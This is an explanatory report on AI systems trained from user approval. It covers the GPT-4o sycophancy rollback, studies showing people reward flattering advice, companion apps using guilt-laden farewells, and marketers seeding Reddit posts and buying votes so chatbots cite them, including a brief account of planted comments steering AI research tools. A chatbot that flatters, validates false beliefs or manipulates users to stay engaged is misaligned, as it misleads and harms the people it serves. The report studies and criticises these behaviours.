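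Cursor gives its users the most control of the three companies. According to its *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, the company can train its models on users' code, prompts and "editor actions" only if Privacy Mode is off. This is a real choice, described in fairly plain language, but individuals make it when they create an account and can easily get it wrong. In *Cursor AI Privacy Settings Guide*, Martisiute (2026) admits to having allowed training by accident. The rival editor Zed promises in its terms not to train on customers' data unless they explicitly opt in. That rule would prevent such mistakes, but far fewer people would probably contribute reactions.

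Agreeing to one company's use of data may also mean less after that company changes hands. In August 2026, Cursor (2026) announced that SpaceX had acquired it, partly to speed up model training. Users who had left Privacy Mode off a year earlier had made that choice when Cursor had a different owner. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reports on an internal inquiry from the weeks before SpaceX introduced its Grok Bot agent in August. The inquiry does not prove that any confidential data was misused.

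People who keep their data out of training can still be affected by it. A programmer in Cursor's Privacy Mode contributes nothing to Composer's next update but can still receive it a few hours later, including any habits it learned from other users. Neither of Cursor's two privacy pages mentions a way to stay out of A/B tests or keep an older version. Similarly, if a chatbot learned from heart reactions to say goodbye too soon, it would still do so with people who withheld their reactions from training.

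## The GPT-4o update and the kinds of answer people approve of

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users complained almost at once that it flattered them excessively, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The usual explanation is that the model learned to flatter because OpenAI trained it on what people liked, and people like flattery. OpenAI has confirmed that it trained on users' approval, and there is fairly good evidence that people often approve of flattery, but it is much less certain how much of the model's flattery came from that training.

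### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI wrote in its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It explained the training in a longer post on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

After fine-tuning a model on examples of good responses, OpenAI uses reinforcement learning with several rewards, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the response. The April update added a reward based on a live signal, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down that people gave ChatGPT's own responses. It also included newer data and changes to memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user between conversations). Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that together they had weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift toward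 sycophancy.

Tests of each change on its own could miss this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary reward scores an honest reply 1 point higher than a flattering one. A change that adds 0.6 points to the flattering reply leaves the honest one ahead by 0.4. Two such changes put the flattering reply ahead by 0.2, although a test of either one alone would have found nothing wrong. OpenAI's posts don't give the real weights or explain what the primary reward measured.

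The posts also differ on whether the use of thumbs ratings was new. OpenAI described it as a normal part of how it teaches its models in the first post, and as an addition in the second. Both descriptions could be true if earlier versions had learned from the ratings in some other way.

### Why the tests didn't stop the launch

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had built many candidate versions of the update and ran A/B tests on the few that scored best for intelligence and safety. The standout was a version known internally as HH. Four employees said that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. Results from OpenAI's tests of behaviour on fixed prompts were also generally good, but none of its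 pre-launch tests specifically tracked sycophancy.

OpenAI has experienced staff try out each new version in what it calls "vibe checks", and some of them thought this one felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a clearer warning from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which found HH too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI followed the A/B results, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

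In its first post, OpenAI proposed a popular remedy, giving more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, but the A/B results cast some doubt on it. Return visits are the obvious way to measure long-term satisfaction, and HH apparently did well on them too, though the test may have been too short for people to tire of the praise. A company that relied on this measure might still have launched HH.

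Once HH was public, one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Two things may explain why users disliked a version that had just won with other users. The people who complain online are not a random sample, and people comparing screenshots can see that the model praises everybody's ideas, while someone rating a single conversation can't.

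OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April, then spent about 24 hours from Monday restoring the previous version. That version, released in March, was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company didn't restore an even earlier version because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

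### What OpenAI has said since

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to announce subtle updates and explain their known limitations. In some cases it would add an "alpha" testing phase for people who opt in. That would come closer to consent than an ordinary A/B test, but neither post describes asking people in the A/B tests for consent or telling them about the tests.

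In its second post, OpenAI called thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings "often useful", because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The company did not promise to stop training on these ratings.

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating. Some users found it cold. In October, six months after HH had won on daily returns, ChatGPT head Nick Turley told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. A spokeswoman told the Times that the company looks at whether people return because that shows ChatGPT is useful to them.

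### How people rate advice that takes their side

The best experimental evidence that people reward flattery comes from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues published in *Science* in March 2026. They ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined being in one of four disputes taken from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum whose members judge who is in the wrong. The forum had blamed the person who posted each dispute, but GPT-4o had taken that person's side. Participants read a reply that either sided with the poster or agreed with the forum. In one of these experiments, the researchers told some participants that a human had written the reply.

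In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the person's behaviour either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after sycophantic advice, in points on seven-point scales.

| Rating | Imagined dispute | Imagined dispute, reply labelled as AI or human | Own conflict, live chat |
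|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Would go back for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief in having been right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

People also trusted the sycophantic adviser more. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, half of those who had received sycophantic advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of the others. Telling people that an AI had written the advice lowered their trust in it but did not reduce its influence. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites other research in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased.

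The experiments' main weakness is that they had no neutral adviser. They show that people prefer a model that takes their side to one that condemns them, but people might have preferred a balanced answer to both. This would be hard to test, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often read "neutral" replies as approval. For the live chats, the researchers also deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts, so the disapproving model must sometimes have been unfair and may have deserved its lower ratings. This objection is weaker for the imagined disputes, where the forum had agreed that the poster was wrong and participants still rated the flattering reply more highly.

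These participants gave informed consent, unlike the people in most of the trials described so far. The live-chat participants also learned afterwards which version they had talked to and that its opinion of them was not a real judgement.

### What people choose when they compare answers

Earlier evidence came from the comparisons that companies use to train reward models. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analyzed 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful response. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and the researchers estimated how each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which response people preferred. But no single feature changed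 a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favored truthfulness.

Some of the apparent preference for flattery may be a preference for fuller answers. In another test, the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored replies to people who had stated a misconception. It scored a well-written reply that agreed with them above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that also explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also tended to prefer corrections with explanations, but less reliably when the misconceptions were harder.

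The most important contrary result comes from Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026). In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, they point out that agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophantic. They used a language model to grade how agreeable each response was and whether the user's claim was valid. The gap in the table is the percentage of comparisons in which people chose the more agreeable response, minus the percentage in which they chose the less agreeable one.

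| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public site for comparing models | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for validation is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. That is a fair reading of the first and last rows. In Chatbot Arena, however, the gap was largest where the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter, the kind of question Cheng and colleagues studied. The preference for agreeable answers there was also about twice as strong when the stakes were high as when they were low.

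Of the three datasets, Chatbot Arena is the most like a live product, because people vote on answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues had conjectured that people are more biased when they do this, and the figures fit, though the datasets differ in many other ways. The 23.4 figure may also rest on few comparisons, since the researchers included any category with more than 100. So the averages are reassuring about paid annotators, but less so about a company that trains on its own users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

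### Thumbs-ups for disempowering conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to study what people approve of when they bring a chatbot a real problem, which experiments and comparisons can't show. They call a conversation potentially disempowering if it could lead someone to believe false things, let the AI make moral judgements for them, or hand over decisions that depend on their own values. Examples include conversations in which a chatbot confirms a user's belief that they are under surveillance, or writes a user's messages to a romantic partner.

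Claude models rated 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, involving false beliefs, made up 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle were at least moderately disempowering in one of the three ways. When a conversation risked distorting someone's beliefs, the cause was usually sycophantic validation and much more rarely fabrication.

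The researchers measured approval in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations in which users had given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Potentially disempowering conversations of all three kinds received a larger share of thumbs-ups than average, and the pattern was consistent across topics.

The share of thumbs-ups was well below average in conversations that showed someone had acted against their own values, often with signs of regret ("it wasn't me"), but above average in those that showed someone had adopted a false belief. People seem to penalise harm they recognise, so their ratings are little help when the harm consists of being misled.

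This evidence is observational, and people chose whether to leave a rating. Someone who already trusts Claude completely may be more likely both to hand over decisions and to give a thumbs-up, without the first causing the second. The data also cannot show how the same person would have rated a more challenging reply.

### Farewells that keep people talking

Approval and engagement can point in opposite directions, and companion apps offer a clear example. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six of these apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, after which the researchers sent a farewell such as "It's time for me to head out." They did this 200 times per app. (Their abstract refers to "real farewells", but no person was actually trying to leave.)

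They then looked for emotional manipulation in the replies, such as guilt, hints that the user would miss something, or a character grabbing the user's arm. Flourish, a well-being app, produced none. The rates for the other five apps averaged 37.4%, with PolyBuzz at 59%, Talkie at 57%, Replika at 31%, Character.ai at 26.5% and Chai at 13.5%.

The researchers tested whether such replies keep people chatting by having 1,161 people talk with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. When the companion replied with an ordinary farewell, people sent 0.23 further messages on average and stayed for 16 seconds. When it said it wanted to tell them one more thing, they sent 3.6 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. Four other manipulative replies also kept people longer than the ordinary farewell, but by less.

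Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, and anger explained some of the extra messages in every manipulative condition. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued, three quarters of people said again that they wanted to leave. In another experiment, manipulative farewells also made people more inclined to quit the app.

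A company that counts further messages as success would reward these replies, while one that trained on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings might well discourage them. Training on heart reactions caused the opposite problem at Meta, where a chatbot learned to say goodbye too early.

The study doesn't show that training on engagement produced the manipulative farewells. Chai had published trials in which it selected replies that kept people talking, yet it had the lowest rate of the five. Some apps may instruct their characters to be clingy, or the models may have learned clinginess from romantic fiction.

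### Did the thumbs make GPT-4o flatter people?

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams at OpenAI, who were in the best position to know, traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked. The company's own posts are less definite. The explanation is plausible, since language models trained on simulated users' approval have learned to validate harmful plans. But OpenAI's posts don't compare two versions that differ only in the thumbs reward, so we can't separate its effect from those of the other changes.

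Thumbs ratings can't be the whole cause, because the model was sycophantic before the update. Altman's complaint covered the March version. Cheng and colleagues drew the disputes in their experiments from cases where a November 2024 version of GPT-4o had sided with people whom the forum blamed. Other companies' models were sycophantic too. Across 11 models from several companies, the models sided with the poster in an average of 51% of cases where the forum blamed the poster.

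Other parts of a chatbot's design can have the same effect. Without training the models further, Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of the user before each question and measured how often 14 models agreed when they shouldn't have. The average rate rose by 7 percentage points, and the rate for GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the ChatGPT model, rose by 21. OpenAI wrote that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. The April update also changed memory, which may have contributed to the sycophancy.

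Models can also become sycophantic without being trained on human approval. The same researchers trained a small model on scores from an AI judge, using 20 pairs of grading instructions. In each pair, one set of instructions emphasised a value such as supportiveness or social harmony, and the other suppressed it. Emphasising the value raised inappropriate agreement from 36.9% to 39.9% on average. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, so the result shows that it can happen but doesn't measure how often.

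Studies of optimising models for approval have had mixed results. Sharma, Tong and colleagues found that during reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to praise work that the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes, though it was already sycophantic when that stage began. When they used the same reward model for best-of-N selection with an earlier Claude model, some kinds of sycophancy became less common.

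Sharma, McCain and colleagues tried best-of-N selection on 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies, using a newer reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Choosing from more candidates did not change the rate of disempowering replies much. A reward model trained only on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might have raised it, but the researchers didn't test one.

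Most likely, the thumbs reward strengthened a tendency GPT-4o already had, while other changes removed some of the restraints on it. The update can't explain everything that went wrong with ChatGPT that year. HH was in general use for only a few days, but the Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with the chatbot, some of which lasted weeks or months.

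## Undisclosed marketing accounts that seek votes on Reddit

Chatbots such as ChatGPT search the web while answering and often quote Reddit threads, which gives marketers a new reason to want popular posts there. A comment praising a product can reach people who never open Reddit. According to The Verge's *Can Reddit fend off a new wave of AI SEO spam?*, Reddit was the site that ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI tools cited most in May 2026. Marketers call the effort to get quoted by chatbots "answer engine optimisation" or "generative engine optimisation".

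According to 404 Media, Triedman, Zhang and Shmatikov at Cornell University found that a planted comment of 13 words on a site like Reddit could fairly consistently make AI research tools repeat spam.

The operator of an undisclosed account that seeks votes might be using them to train an agent live. But a person may just be noting which posts do well, or the operator may have bought the votes. It is usually hard to tell which from outside.

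### Peptide sellers on r/biohackers

Members of the Reddit forum r/biohackers discuss supplements and experimental drugs. In late May 2026 its moderators restricted discussion of hormone replacement therapy and peptides to weekly threads. Peptides are a group of injectable compounds that includes both approved drugs and grey-market products. *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the moderators blamed companies for planting posts for chatbots to pick up, and that they also worried teenagers would buy unsafe products.

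One moderator described a typical campaign in an interview quoted by PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site. Marketers first "warm up" their accounts by posting about unrelated subjects. They then post a vague question on which nearly everybody has an opinion, such as whether vitamin D deserves the hype. After members reply and the thread becomes popular, the marketers slip brand names into the places where they expect a chatbot to look. Some agencies pay real people to post.

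If this is right, people at the agencies work out what succeeds by studying which threads chatbots favour. Much of the engagement is genuine, and the moderators don't mention bought votes in the remarks quoted. Nobody outside the companies knows whether any of them tuned an agent on the votes. Koebler quotes a marketing firm, RedRover, that advertises "an army of agents" to publish blog content and Reddit posts. This claim is about volume and doesn't show that the agents learn from readers' reactions.

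It is also unclear how much votes influence what chatbots quote. Maya Adivi, who moderates r/SkincareAddiction and has a background in marketing, told The Verge that no one knows exactly how to do this kind of optimisation.

### A 60-day trial with engineered engagement

OtterlyAI, a company that tracks how often chatbots cite websites, tried to measure the effect of engagement by using bots to generate it. According to *Reddit GEO in 2026* (Tousseyn, 2026), the company set up four Reddit communities and posted nearly identical threads on the same 60 topics in each, 240 posts in total.

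| Community | Upvotes per thread | Comments per thread |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 20 | 10 |
| C | 50 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 50 |

OtterlyAI reports that, within 60 days, chatbots were citing its communities often enough to rank them sixth against 126 established ones. But its summary gives 474 citations, while its main table gives 3,740, spread over only 21 pages. The design also can't show how much upvotes helped. Community B received both votes and comments, but fewer of each than C and D received separately. Each condition had only one community, so any difference might come from something else about that community.

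Around 22 June 2026, Reddit removed all four communities the company owned, along with every post in them, for content manipulation. Chatbots kept citing the deleted pages for weeks. The last citations ended around 8 August, when ChatGPT sharply reduced its use of Reddit in general.

OtterlyAI is the clearest of the commercial cases because the company has admitted what it did. The votes were fake, and Tousseyn doesn't say whether OtterlyAI ran the bots itself or paid for them. People designed the trial and judged the results, and Tousseyn describes no agent trained on the votes. Votes fixed in advance would have taught an agent nothing about which posts readers liked.

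### Accounts that nobody could identify

Most cases are less clear. The Verge describes an account called Primary-Taro4254, which recommended a skincare company's acid spray in several threads, including threads about unrelated products. A member of r/SkincareAddiction warned others about the account, and a moderator took action. Neither the company nor the account answered The Verge's questions. Outsiders don't know whether a person or a program wrote the comments, whether the writer learned from votes, or whether anyone bought votes for the comments.

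Shanzila Ahmed, founder of the marketing firm ReachLLM, said that ChatGPT had cited some of the firm's posts within a day and that Reddit had since removed some of them, according to The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026). The firm responds by continuing to post so that something is always available to cite. People at ReachLLM evidently watch what works, but they measure success by citations, not votes. Whether the firm also buys votes or tunes an agent is unknown.

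Some companies will identify themselves if a forum gives them a way to. Moderators of the music forum r/indieheads set up a verification process for record labels after uncovering four accounts that they believed labels were secretly running, and dozens of labels have signed up.

### How bought votes corrupt the signal

Novaknown's blog post *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) puts the price of an upvote at $0.02, based on one seller's website. It estimates that about 20 votes, which would cost 40 cents, can lift a post into the range that chatbots quote. That estimate is rough, but buying votes is almost certainly easier than earning them. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015) estimates that 0.25% of Reddit's daily visitors vote on what they view. At that rate, a post would need about 8,000 visitors to earn 20 votes.

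A few early votes can also attract more. In the same study, researchers gave Reddit posts a single upvote or downvote at random. On average, the upvote raised a post's later score and the downvote lowered it. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) attributes the success of "vote nudging" to Reddit's default ranking, which gives more exposure to posts with recent votes. A post with a few upvotes can survive a stray downvote that would otherwise have buried it. A seller can instead downvote other people's posts, which makes honest material look unpopular.

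Bought votes are worse than random errors for someone who later trains a model on the archive. In an invented example, a developer counts a comment as successful if its score passes a threshold. Careful answers in a product forum succeed 30% of the time and personal testimonials 20%. If random errors reverse 10% of the labels, the apparent rates become 34% and 26%. The gap shrinks, but a reward model would still score careful answers higher, and more data would make that ranking more reliable.

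Now suppose that sellers buy votes for a fraction $b$ of the testimonials and that all of those succeed. The testimonials' apparent success rate is

$$b + 0.2(1-b) = 0.2 + 0.8b,$$

which exceeds 30% once $b$ is more than one in eight. The reward model then prefers testimonials, and more data of the same kind only makes it more confident in the mistake. An agent trained on its scores might start describing how well a cream worked on its own skin, even though nobody had asked it to advertise anything.

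Under KARMA's threshold of 40% of the parent comment's score, a reply with one point beneath a comment with 50 would be labeled a failure, but 19 bought votes, costing 38 cents in total, would change the label to success.

Removing the fake votes later doesn't fully repair the data. The real votes they attracted remain, and an archive that copied the score before the removal still includes the fake votes.

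Bought votes are a problem for a marketer who also wants to train an agent, because they don't measure readers' reactions. The marketer could buy 20 votes for every post and compare only the votes each post earns beyond those. The bought votes would help the posts reach readers, whose own votes would be the live signal.

### What Reddit does about it

Reddit polices accounts with automated detection, volunteer moderators and occasional checks that a person is behind an account. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced the current policy on bots on 25 March 2026. PPC Land reports that permitted automated accounts now carry an "[App]" label, and that Reddit may ask an account that behaves suspiciously to confirm that a person is behind it. Huffman called such requests rare. Accounts can pass with Face ID or a passkey, a login credential stored on a device or in a password manager, and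 Reddit may restrict those that fail, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*. Reddit later clarified that its rules require AI agents to register and identify themselves, and prohibit using automation to create accounts.

Huffman published figures for fake votes on 16 June, PPC Land reports, and Reddit announced new detection tools based on language models on 6 July.

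| Announced in 2026 | What Reddit reported | Daily figure |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Bot accounts removed | 100,000 on average |
| 16 June | Views of spam prevented | Up to 23 million |
| 16 June | Inauthentic votes revoked | Nearly 2 million |
| 6 July | Spam posts and comments caught by improved automated systems, January–March | 25,000 |

Reddit also said that users saw 20% less spam in the first quarter. The Star reports this as a drop from a year earlier, whereas Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* (2026) reports it as a drop from the previous three months.

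Reddit revokes two million votes a day, but the figures don't show whether that is nearly all the fake votes or a small fraction of them. Moderators also removed more than 81 million posts and comments in the second half of 2025, roughly 440,000 a day, although many were just off-topic and automated tools handled about two thirds of the removals.

Revoking votes may not deter buyers much on its own. If Reddit removed nine out of ten purchased votes, a marketer who wanted 20 to remain would need to buy 200, for about $4. Losing a warmed-up account or an entire community, as OtterlyAI did, is a much larger penalty.

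### What detection can miss

Someone whom an agency pays to post will pass Reddit's check for a human. Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026) quotes Huffman as writing that Reddit wants to confirm that there is a person behind an account, not who the person is. Reddit also has no sitewide rule against AI-written text, so the same person could paste in an agent's comments and report the votes to its operator, who could train the agent on them as they come in.

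Passkeys show that someone performed a physical action, but not that different accounts belong to different people, so one person could vouch for many accounts.

Moderators often rely on an account's history, which is how people caught the skincare account. Reddit now lets users hide that history, and moderators say bot farms take advantage of this. Reddit's own systems can still access the hidden posts.

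The wording of a comment is also unreliable evidence. *TeleTwin* (2026), a study of influence operations on Telegram, notes that detectors of machine-written text are only somewhat reliable on short social media posts in several languages. It also cites a simulation in which detectors trained on older bots became less accurate against bots that used language models.

Human moderators use a different clue, the advertiser's agenda. Dan, a moderator of the weight-loss forum r/loseit, told The Verge that ordinary people may not mention a new smartwatch's brand, while promoters cram in exact names and praise. Training on votes may remove this clue first. If readers downvote comments that sound like advertisements, an agent rewarded for votes would learn to sound less like one.

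The moderators of r/biohackers worry that stricter detection could punish members who simply like a product. Reddit won't disclose which signals its systems use, for fear of helping spammers, so outsiders can't measure how often it misses marketing accounts or flags genuine members. The Zurich experiment provides a partial check, since Reddit's filters missed 13 of its 34 accounts.

### Coordinated accounts that test messages

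A group of AI accounts could test messages much faster than one account can. If one version of a message succeeds 10% of the time and another 15%, an operator would need roughly 700 posts of each to detect the difference reliably. One account posting ten times a day would take 140 days to make those 1,400 posts, but 100 accounts posting twice a day would take a week. The repetition would also give Reddit a pattern to look for, as OtterlyAI's matching threads did.

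Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn of groups of AI agents that collaborate and adapt to the people around them. This is a forecast, and they add that the swarms' eventual effect "is not predetermined". *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) divides the threat into levels. At the third, agents change their messages or targets in response to engagement signals, with less human supervision. At the fourth, they also revise their own intermediate goals. The paper says the components are already emerging but that fully autonomous, self-reinforcing swarms are "not yet proven to be widely deployed".

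*TeleTwin* cites documented cases of botnets powered by language models but doesn't establish that they learned from votes. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) looked for machine-generated text on Reddit and found that it received about as much engagement as human writing, and in a few cases more. So readers' votes don't reliably filter out machine-written posts, and an agent trained on those votes would get plenty of positive feedback.

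A group of accounts might post more of what wins votes over time because software is updating an agent based on those votes, or because an employee is reading the scores and rewriting the prompt. An investigator who saw the change would still need the operator's records to tell which was happening.

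## What the law requires of companies and researchers

A university team that wants to test an AI agent's persuasiveness on strangers usually needs an ethics board to review its plan, and the board may require informed consent. A company can often run a similar test on its own users without asking anyone. Few laws deal with the test itself. Recent ones mostly regulate an agent's behavior toward people, such as passing for human or flattering a child, while data protection law covers what happens to people's words.

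### Whom the research rules bind

The US Common Rule covers research that a federal agency conducts or pays for, and some universities promise to apply it to their other studies too. It defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A company comparing two versions of its chatbot is usually spending its own money to learn about its own product, so the rule doesn't apply. Publishing the results, as Meta and Chai did, makes the comparison look more like research but doesn't make it federally funded. Meta's internal board used the Common Rule's vocabulary when it approved the trial of heart reactions as "minimal risk", probably without any legal duty to do so.

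Maryland is an exception. Since 2002, state law has required anyone who does research on human subjects there to follow the federal rules, whoever funds it. The law professor James Grimmelmann argued in 2014 that Facebook's emotional contagion study had broken this law, but no court seems to have considered the argument.

Switzerland's Human Research Act applies to both companies and universities, but it covers only research on diseases and on the structure and function of the human body. A study of whether comments change people's opinions probably falls outside the Act. If so, the Zurich team's duty to seek consent came from the university's rules and professional codes rather than the Act.

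### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, can apply to organisations outside the EU if people in the EU use their systems' output. It takes effect in stages, some of which were postponed by an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm Cooley reports that the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026. The dates below come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, and from the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026).

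| Provision | Requirement | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5 | No harmful manipulation, and no harmful exploitation of certain vulnerabilities | 2 February 2025 |
| Article 50(1) | People must know they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 50(2) | AI-generated output must carry a machine-readable mark | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
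| Rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III | Risk management, human oversight and other safeguards | 2 December 2027 |

Article 5 bans "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" only when they appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The separate ban on exploiting vulnerabilities covers only those due to age, disability, or a social or economic situation, a list that does not include loneliness or gullibility by themselves.

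Article 5's ban on "purposefully" manipulative techniques covers those that have either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour, so it may apply to a chatbot that learned to manipulate people from their approval without anyone intending it. In guidelines from February 2025, which don't bind the courts, the European Commission took the view that a system can fall under the ban even if it learned the techniques by itself, for example by gaming human feedback.

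Article 50(1) requires providers to design their systems so that people "are informed that they are interacting with an AI system", unless that is obvious. It doesn't require a provider to tell people that their reactions will train the next version.

Articles 60 and 61 of the EU AI Act come closest to the consent rules of academic research. A provider that tests a high-risk system in real-world conditions, outside an official "sandbox", needs the authorities to approve its plan. With narrow exceptions for law enforcement, it also needs "freely-given informed consent" from participants beforehand, and they can withdraw at any time. These rules apply to companies, but only for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education, credit scoring and influencing how people vote. General assistants, companions and coding agents aren't on the list. The consent duty may also have little practical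 effect before December 2027, when the rules for Annex III systems begin to apply.

The Act is more lenient towards researchers than towards companies in one respect, because it exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A university could try to claim this exemption for a persuasion bot, but a marketing agency running the same software could not. It is unclear whether the exemption covers a bot that posts on a public forum.

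### European data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing data "revealing racial or ethnic origin, political opinions" and several other traits unless an exception applies. This rule can also cover inferred traits. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that it covered publishing the name of an official's partner, because the name could reveal sexual orientation. A program that infers a person's politics from their old posts is a more direct example of such inference.

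Explicit consent is one exception, and another covers data that the person has "manifestly made public". Someone who writes "as a lifelong socialist" on Reddit has presumably done that, but it is much less clear that the exception covers political views a model infers from 100 comments about rent and cycling. Scientific research is also an exception, but it needs a basis in EU or national law and suitable safeguards.

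A company doesn't necessarily need consent to process ordinary personal data. It can rely on a "legitimate interest" if the processing is necessary and people's rights do not outweigh that interest. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, accepted in December 2024 that this could justify training AI models, depending on facts such as whether people could reasonably expect it. A company relying on a legitimate interest must tell users about the training, and they can object, so this is in effect an opt-out system.

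Conversations with a chatbot often contain sensitive data. If someone describes their depression and taps a heart on the reply, a legitimate interest alone doesn't justify training on that exchange.

### American and Chinese rules on bots and engagement

California's older bot law, in force since July 2019, prohibits using a bot "with the intent to mislead the other person about its artificial identity". It applies only if the person using the bot aims to deceive people about the content of its messages in order to sell something or influence a vote in an election. The law defines a bot as an account whose posts are all or nearly all "not the result of a person". Undisclosed marketing accounts on Reddit could break this law if software runs them, but an employee who pastes in AI-written text might not.

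A Federal Trade Commission rule is more useful against those marketers. Since October 2024, it has banned fake consumer reviews, including AI-generated ones, and buying fake indicators of social media influence for commercial purposes. Someone who buys upvotes to make a product look popular may well be breaking it.

The newer laws cover chatbots that can sustain a relationship with a user. The table's American entries come mostly from Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026), and the Chinese entry comes from the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services*.

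| Law | Main rule on disclosure or engagement | Protects | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Notice if "a reasonable person would be misled" into thinking the chatbot is human | All users, with extra reminders for minors | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| California SB 1119 | Time limits on chatbot use | Minors | Signed 10 September 2026 |
| Oregon SB 1546 | No "variable rewards or affirmations to reinforce behavior or maximize engagement" | Minors | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
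| Washington HB 2225 | No "excessive praise designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use" | Minors | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| China's interim measures | No "excessively catering to users, inducing emotional dependence or addiction" | All users | In force since 15 July 2026 |

California's SB 243 doesn't regulate engagement. SB 1119 goes further, and also requires chatbot operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that OpenAI supported SB 1119. Another law that the governor signed the same day requires social media companies either to stop offering features such as infinite scroll to users under 16 or to keep those users off the platform.

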